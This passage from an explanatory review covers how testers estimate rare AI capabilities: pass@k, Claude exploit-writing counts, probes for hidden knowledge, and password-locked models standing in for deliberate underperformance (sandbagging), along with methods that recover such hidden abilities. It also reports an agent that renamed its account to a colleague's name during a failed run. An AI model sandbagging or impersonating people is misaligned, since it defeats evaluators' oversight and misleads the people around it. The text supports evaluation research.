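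Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise for best-of-*N* sampling, in which the model writes *N* answers and a checker picks the best. They compare the model, π̂, with a reference distribution of answers, π, such as the pre-training data or an expert's solutions. The coverage profile is

Cov_*N*(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(*y* | *x*) / π̂(*y* | *x*) ≥ *N* ]

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* is an answer drawn from the reference. The formula gives the share of reference answers that are at least *N* times less probable under the model than under the reference, so lower is better. If the reference gives a proof a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.0001, the ratio is 1,000, and the model needs roughly 1,000 times as many samples as the reference to produce it. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-*N* can match the reference if and only if the model covers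 it well.

Average loss gives only a weak guarantee of coverage. The number of samples it can guarantee to be enough grows exponentially with the loss, and the loss on a whole answer generally grows with its length, so the guarantee is useless for long answers. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that the loss got worse as answers got longer, but coverage did not. They also found that coverage could get worse during training while the loss kept improving, so a developer who chose the saved copy with the lowest loss could get a model that was worse at finding rare answers.

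Reinforcement learning also depends on coverage, because it can reward a correct answer only if the model writes one. If a trainer draws 16 attempts at a problem with *p* = 0.0001, there is a 99.8% chance that all of them fail. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe the role of coverage in reinforcement learning as less well understood than its role in best-of-*N*. Researchers still dispute whether such training can produce solutions that the base model would not reach even at a very large *k*.

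Coverage in this sense concerns whole answers. It is close to full-solution support, which is the probability that a model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of samples. In general, nobody can calculate the coverage profile directly, because the probabilities in the reference distribution are unknown. The profile also depends on the chosen reference, and a model that covers one expert's solutions badly may solve the same problems in another way. In practice, testers still have to draw samples and check them.

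### What can make the samples misleading

Random guessing can easily produce a short correct answer. On a four-option question, it has a pass@10 of 94%. If the answer is a three-digit number, a thousand random guesses will include it about 63% of the time. A high pass@*k* on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of capability unless it is well above the rate for guessing, or the tester also reads the working. A long program that passes a thorough set of tests is much better evidence.

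Pass@*k* also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the *k*. A version of Codex trained further on correct functions solved 37.7% of Chen, Tworek and colleagues' problems with one sample. With 100 samples and the problems' own tests to pick out a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from sampling therefore came from using the tests as a checker. An attacker can see at once whether attack code has worked, but would need a laboratory to find out whether a synthesis had. The checker must also be very accurate when successes are rare. If *p* is 0.0001 and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand, about ten wrong answers will get through for every right one.

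The value of *p* depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a higher temperature produces more varied answers, which helps when only one has to be right. A hundred failed answers sampled at a low temperature may be nearly identical.

Prompts cause a similar problem, because all the attempts made with one prompt share its faults. Suppose one prompt in 20 succeeds half the time and the others never work, so the average success rate is 2.5%. If a tester runs 120 trials with a new prompt each time, the chance that every trial fails is only about 5%, as the rule of three implies. If the tester picks one prompt and runs it 120 times, that chance is 95%. Real users can also do better than independent sampling suggests, because they can use methods in which each attempt builds on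 the last, such as repairing a program after reading its error messages. Kazdan and colleagues exclude these methods, but much of what current AI agents do relies on them.

### Two exploits, then 181

Anthropic has published counts of how often several of its Claude models succeeded at writing exploits, programs that use a security flaw to run an attacker's code. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox web browser, and Anthropic's researchers then asked it to write exploits. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of several hundred attempts succeeded, at a total cost of about $4,000. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had succeeded 181 times.

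Anthropic describes the repeated test in the system card for Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Each trial starts from one of 50 categories of browser crash, and the model gets five trials per category, 250 in all. It must copy a secret file, which requires running code that the browser should not allow. The test omits the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain such an attack. The percentages for the two early models come from *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the card's charts, and those for later models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

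| Model | Working exploits in 250 trials | Share of trials | Trials with at least partial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 72.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% | at least 98.0% |

The early count was a warning that a smaller test would probably have missed. At a success rate of 0.8%, 50 trials produce no successes about two times out of three. The two exploits also meant that the capability was already available, in effect, for about $2,000 per working exploit. Ben Asher and colleagues called the result concerning and wrote that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long.

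But the count could not be used to predict how soon or how far the rate would rise. Two successes in 250 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.1% to 2.9%, and none of those rates would have predicted the next model's rate. Trends on other benchmarks would not have helped much. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues note that Claude's success rates on two other security benchmarks had doubled, one in six months and the other in four. Even at the faster pace, going from 0.8% to 72% would have taken more than two years.

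Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. *Firefox 147* reports that when testers removed those bugs, the rate of working exploits fell to 4.4%, though Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials. The jump from 2 to 181 therefore came largely from learning to exploit two flaws reliably, and learning to exploit just a few flaws can raise an average success rate very quickly. The jump is also not a clear case of a rare success becoming common, because Mythos Preview was a new model, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its exploits to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than explicit training for the task.

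In a different test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash they caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution. By the rule of three, its rate of complete control was below about 0.04%. Mythos Preview achieved complete control on ten targets, or about 0.14%, more than three times that limit. The limit may well have been correct for Opus 4.6, but it did not apply to Mythos Preview, which has different weights.

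Models can reach the lower steps of such a scale before they reach the top. In ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21. No other model achieved it on any flaw in the same set-up, though one did on two flaws with its developer's own scaffold. Opus 4.6 never achieved full code execution in the test, but it built some of the intermediate tools that a full exploit needs, which earlier models could not do.

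## Knowledge a model holds but does not produce

Repeated sampling finds only the answers that a model writes, but the weights may also hold information that almost never reaches the output. Testers can look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, or by fine-tuning the model briefly and testing it again. With either method, training on examples of the task may supply the information that testers hope to find.

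### Ranking an answer without writing it

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure a model's knowledge of each question by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one. *K* is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to its outputs, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it replies "correct" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge hidden if the internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than every external score.

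Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label, and each had one right answer that was hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer by hand if it had not come up.

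The table shows Gemma's scores for one question, which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
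| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe gave a higher *K* than any external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so a tester can't assume that two models will have similar gaps.

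For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the correct answer first for about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions. Counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1% lowers the 9% to 7.2%. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures on a question show only that the success rate is probably below 0.3%, so the model might produce some of these answers if sampled more.

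Gekhman and colleagues describe these cases as perfect knowledge, but that term is too strong for any single question. A probe that could only narrow the candidates to six, and then scored those six at random, would rank the correct answer first one time in six, which is about the rate they observed. Narrowing a long list to six takes information about the answer, but less than knowing it does.

The hidden knowledge was also hard to use. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but an ordinary user could not add them.

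### What a probe can learn by itself

The main objection to probes is that the classifier may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the internal states preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The probe's accuracy would then be weak evidence of what the model had computed.

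Their remedy is a control task with random labels. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, so they also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags beforehand, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the internal values, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's score on the real tags was much better evidence about ELMo because that probe was less able to memorise tags.

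The control is itself flawed, because its score depends on the model's states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the researchers probed a model with random weights. A control also has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer when patched in elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers built their controls by shuffling labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes still beat them.

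Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this objection. They used a linear probe and removed overlaps between its 2,000 training questions and the test, so learning who married whom in the training set would not help with a different couple. They also trained mostly on questions the model could answer, using its own mistakes as the wrong examples. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer to a question, without being able to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

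Results from truthfulness probes depend heavily on the choice of false statements. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, re-examined an earlier probe whose test included falsehoods as crude as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". For one model, the best layer gave 71% accuracy on statements built from templates and 64% on sentences the model had generated. Servedio and colleagues conclude that the earlier findings hold only in part and that probes still generalise poorly to text that models write.

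One weakness in Gekhman and colleagues' design is that the probe may have partly learned what database entries look like, since its correct training examples matched them exactly and the wrong ones were answers sampled at a high temperature. This would favour the correct answers added by hand. Adding wrong entries from the same database to the candidates would test for this bias. A probe preference for answers the model is likely to write cannot explain the result, because it would have counted against answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

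Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe may find a property that plays no part in the model's original task, and good controls on the probe don't rule this out. Testers can check by changing the internal state and seeing whether the output changes. A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a failed linear probe shows only that the information is not linearly readable at the point where the tester looked (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

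### From recognising an answer to giving it

Recognising an answer is a separate capability from producing it, but a model that can recognise an answer may need only a better prompt to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues asked for answers without reasoning, so their 1,000 samples covered only one kind of elicitation.

A very small hint is often enough for a model to produce an answer it had got wrong. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. The hint gives away some information, since anyone told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones of the same type and similar probability, such as "L"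 for London. Four models showed a real but weak preference for the correct start, continuing more confidently from it in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

The models could rarely use that preference to find the answer unaided. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and pick its most confident answer. Two-thirds of the questions had a correct answer among the candidates, but accuracy hardly improved because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong start. It did much better when it could reason in writing. With 16 samples, it fixed 77% of the errors that the first-token hint had corrected.

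In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in larger models without using probes. Using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text before it on the page. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four tests in another set. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each of those four tests would pass them all only about 75% of the time.

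In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. The definitions don't explain this difference. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems hidden may often need the right context to surface. If so, much of what a probe finds is latent in the ordinary sense, and a tester who lets the model reason has a good chance of bringing it out.

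### Models with a known hidden ability

Natural failures are poor tests of an elicitation method because nobody knows for certain what the model could have done. Researchers therefore build models with a hidden ability they already know about. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. These models are also rough stand-ins for a model that deliberately underperforms on a test.

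Greenblatt and colleagues hid models' abilities in programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Fine-tuning on good worked answers was the most reliable way to recover these abilities. For tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, though code criticism never quite recovered fully. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples.

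They also tried reinforcement learning, with up to about 32,000 attempts and only a pass or fail grade as feedback. It recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because there were too few correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail when the model rarely produces correct answers, even if the ability is certainly in the weights.

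*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more methods on two kinds of task, multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects and code generation. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for code, and steering by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal states failed.

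Le and colleagues revise the verdict on steering. They record a model's internal states with the ability switched on and switched off, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction, *v*. Adding a fixed amount along *v* can fall short or overshoot. They instead set the state's position along *v* to its usual value when the ability is on, *t*, and leave the rest of the state alone:

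*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

Here *h* is the original state and *h*′ the altered one. They make this change in a few carefully chosen layers.

The exact position along this direction matters because the lock has a threshold. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, another common kind of steering, does not reach that threshold.

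On eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on school science questions, about as much as fine-tuning. When Le and colleagues varied the amount of data on two models, two paired examples recovered 97% and five recovered all of the lost accuracy. The method recovered 94% and 99% on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% on a third. For code, it worked on three models specialised in programming but recovered only 39% on a general one.

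These figures overstate how useful steering would be to an outside tester, because the examples of the unlocked state came from running the model with its password, and a tester who had the password would have less need of steering. A direction learned from unlocked answers to school science questions recovered about 90% of a hidden ability on hazardous subjects, so the examples need not come from the dangerous task. But without any use of the password, steering recovered only about 28%, whereas fine-tuning had not needed the password.

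Le and colleagues also tested models with circuit-breaking, which is further training that disrupts the model's internal states. Their own method then recovered nothing, and the other methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered at most 19%. The model performed almost normally when given the password, so the ability was still there.

### Did fine-tuning reveal the ability or teach it?

The researchers know that a locked model had the ability before fine-tuning. When an ordinary model succeeds after fine-tuning, the examples may have revealed an ability it already had or taught it a new one. Developers need to know which when they fine-tune a model, whether to find out before release the worst it could do or to predict what later models will do.

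If a model needs very few examples to show an ability, that suggests the ability was latent, since one solved problem cannot teach a model to program. Needing more examples proves much less about whether the ability was latent. The locked models needed a few hundred examples for MMLU, although they certainly had the knowledge. Each answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits, so 500 answers carry at most 125 bytes, about as much as a long sentence.

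Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, and the locked models then outperformed Llama 7B. The examples could not have supplied that extra ability directly, so it probably came from the locked models' own weights. On two of the four tasks, accuracy rose slightly even when the answers came from the very weak model that the locked model had been imitating.

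Held-out tasks can show whether a model already knew a fact before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 500 marriages cannot teach a model who married someone outside the list, so if it then names that person's spouse reliably, it already had the information. Skills are harder to judge because a newly taught skill also carries over to new problems. For example, a model that learns long division from one set of numbers can apply it to others.

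Transfer between distant subjects is better evidence that a skill was latent. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one branch of mathematics completely unlocked the others, and that training could carry over between mathematics and programming. This transfer sometimes occurred even when each subject had its own password. But transfer between groups of MMLU subjects was uneven, and fine-tuning on a subject outside the locked ones was not very effective. A model can therefore have an ability that training on a related task fails to bring out.

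A control model helps show how much the fine-tuning examples could teach by themselves. The tester uses the same examples to fine-tune a model known to lack the ability, ideally an earlier saved copy of the model under test or a model whose pre-training left out the subject. If the control improves as much as the model under test, the examples were enough to teach the ability. If only the model under test improves, the ability may have been latent, but that model may also just be better at learning new things. The random-weight models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used are therefore a weak control, because they lack both the skill in question and the ability to understand language.

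The amount of data and computing power needed to get a dangerous ability from a model may matter more than whether the ability was latent. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with little of either may be able to bring out a latent capability. But if 50 public examples and an hour of fine-tuning are enough, an attacker can have the ability whether the examples revealed it or taught it. Whether it was latent still matters for someone who can prompt the model but cannot change its weights.

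### How far locked models resemble natural failures

Locked models are probably easier to unlock than many natural failures are to correct. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a lock can be a simple rule that depends on a password, while a natural failure may depend on the context in a much more complicated way. They had also trained most of their models to be especially good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. The locked model was also imitating a weaker model that attempted the task, so some of its answers were right by luck, and reinforcement learning could reward those answers.

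Most of the locks were also added to finished models with a small amount of fine-tuning. To test whether this mattered, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions, locking some from the start of training and others afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The difference is modest, but the models and the task were both far simpler than a real language model and its work.

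Le and colleagues' results suggest a deeper difference between locked models and natural recall failures. In their locked models, one direction controlled whether the ability appeared, whatever the subject. But a direction taken from a model prompted to give wrong answers recovered almost nothing in a password-locked one. The natural recall failures Calderon and colleagues found vary from fact to fact. Gemini 3 Pro could recall 85% of the facts it had encoded from popular Wikipedia pages, but only 63% of those from obscure ones. A single controlling direction is unlikely to explain that pattern, and Le and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on a naturally occurring case.

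If an elicitation method fails on a simple lock, it is probably unreliable elsewhere too. Even a method that succeeds may miss abilities that ordinary training has left hidden.

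## Tasks made of many steps

As in the ten-field form example, a model that usually gets each part of a task right may still almost never complete the whole task. Testers can look for such tasks by measuring primitive coverage, or how reliably the model carries out each step when told which step to do.

### How step rates multiply

When steps differ in difficulty, the success rate on the whole task is the product of the separate step rates, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*N*. This again assumes independent errors. Wang, Li and colleagues, who proposed the null and feasible sets, work through a case with five steps. At 0.3 per step, the probability of completing the task is 0.3^5, or about 0.0024, which is deep in the null set. At 0.7 per step, it is 0.168, which is in the feasible set. Slightly more than doubling the step rate therefore raises the success rate on the whole task 69-fold.

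They write that at the lower rate a tester would see no successes in 128 samples, but there is about a 27% chance of seeing at least one. The steps are much easier to measure. Twenty trials of each step, 100 in all, would produce about six successes per step, while 100 trials of the whole task would have a 78% chance of producing none.

Longer tasks make the effect stronger. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with probability *s* if its accuracy per step is always *p* and any error is fatal:

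*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% about 693. On a task of 500 steps, the first model would succeed 0.7% of the time and the second 61%. A short test of single steps could easily miss this difference, because the worse model would get through 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, compared with 90% for the better one.

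### Training on single operations

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the product rule on made-up algebras that could not have appeared in the models' pre-training data. In one of them, letters stand for digits in base 7 and each number is a move forward or back. "FWD(ad) + BACK(ef)" means 3 − 33, so the answer is "BACK(ec)", or −30. They trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by reinforcement learning on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations. They measured the step rates by giving the model the correct result of the earlier operations and asking only for the next one.

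Success rates on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. Of the problems that the untrained models had failed in all 128 samples, 22.6% became feasible after training, with an average success rate of about 0.60.

This is good evidence that more reliable steps can produce sudden success, but the test was favourable. The operations are written in the expression, so the model hardly has to plan. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the product matches the true rate. The correlation would be perfect even if the true rate were always half the product. At a correlation of 0.69, the product accounts for only about half of the variation.

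Some of the Llama and Gemma models started near zero on both measures. The product explained why they failed, but a tester with only those numbers could not have known how far training would raise the step rates. Training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some operations they had already mastered, so a task that depends on one of those operations could become harder even as the average step rate rises.

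### Errors that follow errors

Suppose a task is a fixed sequence of steps that must all be correct. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact chance of completing the task if each rate is the chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. The result is an approximation if testers measure each step in isolation and assume that the rates stay the same in a long run.

Sinha and colleagues found that models often become less accurate at each step as a task goes on. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, and its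 accuracy per turn dropped during the run.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason in writing before answering did not. A tester who measures steps only from clean starting points would miss this decline.

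Clustered errors instead make success more likely than the product suggests, as on the form. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was correct, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong overall. Multiplying the average accuracy over 50 steps would then predict a flawless run 9% of the time, but the actual figure would be 22%.

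Success rates on real tasks can also be lower or higher than the product rule predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the rule predicts 33%. Across all ten models in the same experiment, however, the average fell from 76.3% on short tasks to only 50.5% on long ones. For a model with that average short-task rate, the rule predicts 34% on long tasks.

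Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, had suggested that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need for the task. He gave up that view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data. If *h* is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the curve gives a success rate at length *t* of

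0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

A constant risk corresponds to *k* = 1, but Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6. Using 0.6 instead of 1 raises the predicted success rate from 0.1% to 6% for a task ten times as long as *h*, and lowers it from 93% to 84% for a task a tenth as long as *h*. Averaging may explain part of this pattern, since tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and the easy ones keep the average success rate up. Ord also warns that another curve fits slightly better and gives very different answers at the extremes, so extrapolations to very long tasks deserve little trust.

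### Recovery and alternative paths

The product rule treats every error as fatal, but a model that notices an error may be able to repair it. If it repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error per step falls from ε to ε(1 − *r*). With a 5% error rate per step and 100 steps, the chance of success is 0.6% without repair and 37% if the model repairs four out of five errors.

Actual recovery rates are well below that. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B repaired about 19% of its wrong steps on two sets of multi-turn tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 69.5% of runs that contained a mistake never recovered to solve the task.

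Recovering from mistakes also seems to be a separate skill from getting steps right the first time. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) covers computer tasks of 60 or more steps, in which mistakes typically went unnoticed for 17 steps. Fine-tuning a model on successful runs raised its success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training aimed at recovery worked much better. With it, a model that solved only 24.5% of tasks from a clean start could rescue 14.9% of the runs that a much stronger model, Kimi-K3, had spoiled. Kimi-K3 itself could rescue fewer. Tests that start each step from a correct state don't measure recovery.

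Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In another run they describe, an agent had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Because all 95 runs failed, they can't show how often agents recover from errors. But they suggest that agents could avoid many failures by checking their beliefs against information they already have.

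A model may also reach the goal by a path the tester didn't think of. If it has three independent methods that each work 10% of the time and can try them all, it succeeds about 27% of the time. Multiplying the success rates of the steps in any one method would give only 10%.

### Choosing the next step

Step tests specify what the model should do next, but the full task usually doesn't. If a model chooses the right next step half the time and carries it out correctly 95% of the time, step tests predict a 77% success rate over five steps, while the true rate is 2.4%. The missing skill is composition, which means choosing, ordering and joining the steps.

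*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps a model to be told the steps. For each mathematics problem, a strong model wrote a roadmap that listed intermediate goals but not the answers to them. Of 38 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed, it solved 45% within eight attempts when given the roadmap for the problem, but only 13% when given a roadmap for a different problem or general advice to break the problem down. In a trial with only ten programming problems, 6.5% of attempts passed without help, 41.2% with a roadmap, and 88.8% with the roadmap and working code for the parts.

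They also tested six models on 354 problems, chosen because a base model had failed them despite being able to solve their intermediate steps. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the tested model solved every tested step separately but still failed when given the roadmap and all the intermediate answers. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%.

Wang, Ma and colleagues call this the composition gap. The gap is real, but its size is uncertain because it includes other kinds of failure. They neither tested nor supplied the final step, since its answer is the answer to the whole problem, and some roadmaps left out a necessary step. A model could therefore fail because it couldn't do a step that nobody had tested. The researchers gave another small model 18 problems that they had judged to be real failures of composition, along with the intermediate answers,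 and it solved 16. The clearest remaining case is a problem with two intermediate steps. Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts, but still failed the whole problem eight times out of eight when given both answers. Another model solved it six times out of eight with the same help.

The product rule works best when the plan is supplied and each step starts with a fresh context. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divided a disk-moving puzzle among many agents whose prompts all contained the same strategy. The correct move was known at every step, so the researchers could estimate the error rate from a random sample of steps before the full run. The error rate per step stayed stable as they added disks. Few dangerous tasks have a known strategy and a known correct answer at every step.

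### Testing by milestones

Dangerous capability evaluations use the product rule to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two such methods in 2024, and *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests both.

The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent at each stage with the earlier ones already completed, using either a human-written solution or the agent's own successful work. They run each stage many times and multiply the success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. For the same number of runs, this estimate is less noisy than one from testing the whole task, because every stage gets enough trials even if the agent rarely reaches it unaided.

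The other method, expert best-of-*N*, is for tasks on which the agent fails even with milestones. At each turn, the model writes *N* possible continuations, and the software sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If that is number *i* on the list, the method charges

log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits

of help. The first continuation costs 1 bit, the second about 2.6 and the tenth about 6.8. To turn help into an estimate of unaided success, testers add up the bits and calculate 2^(−bits). This amounts to multiplying 1/2 for every first choice, 1/6 for every second choice, 1/12 for every third choice, and so on.

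Højmark and colleagues compared both methods with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Correct final answer | Every milestone correct, in order | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-*N* estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 95% | 73% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
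| Calculating a volume of freon | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Modifying a script twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

When a run had to pass every milestone in order, the true success rate fell within the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten, and the method consistently underestimated success because agents reached correct answers without following the prescribed path. Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks, which suit the method, so the error is probably larger for open-ended work such as debugging a big program. Underestimating success is dangerous because an attacker needs only the result.

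Expert best-of-*N* did much worse. Its basic fault is that even a trivial step adds at least 1 bit and so at least halves the estimate. The doubling task has eight milestones, and taking the first choice at each one gives an estimate of (1/2)^8, or 0.4%, for a task that the model completes 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues point out that a better conversion formula can't fix this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can raise its bit count to that of a hard task while barely changing its success rate.

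The bit count doesn't give the probability of unaided success, but the expert's choices are still informative. If an expert can steer a model to a complete solution by choosing only among the model's own continuations, the model can produce every necessary step but can't reliably choose the right one.

### What forty failures can certify

Models often fail every trial in a milestone test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a record implies about an agent that can keep trying. Its example comes from Phuong and colleagues, who tested two of Google's early Gemini models on a task with four milestones. Each model failed all ten unguided trials at every milestone.

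An attempt here means one try at one milestone. If every failure erases all progress, the record is enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. That limit falls to ten attempts if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

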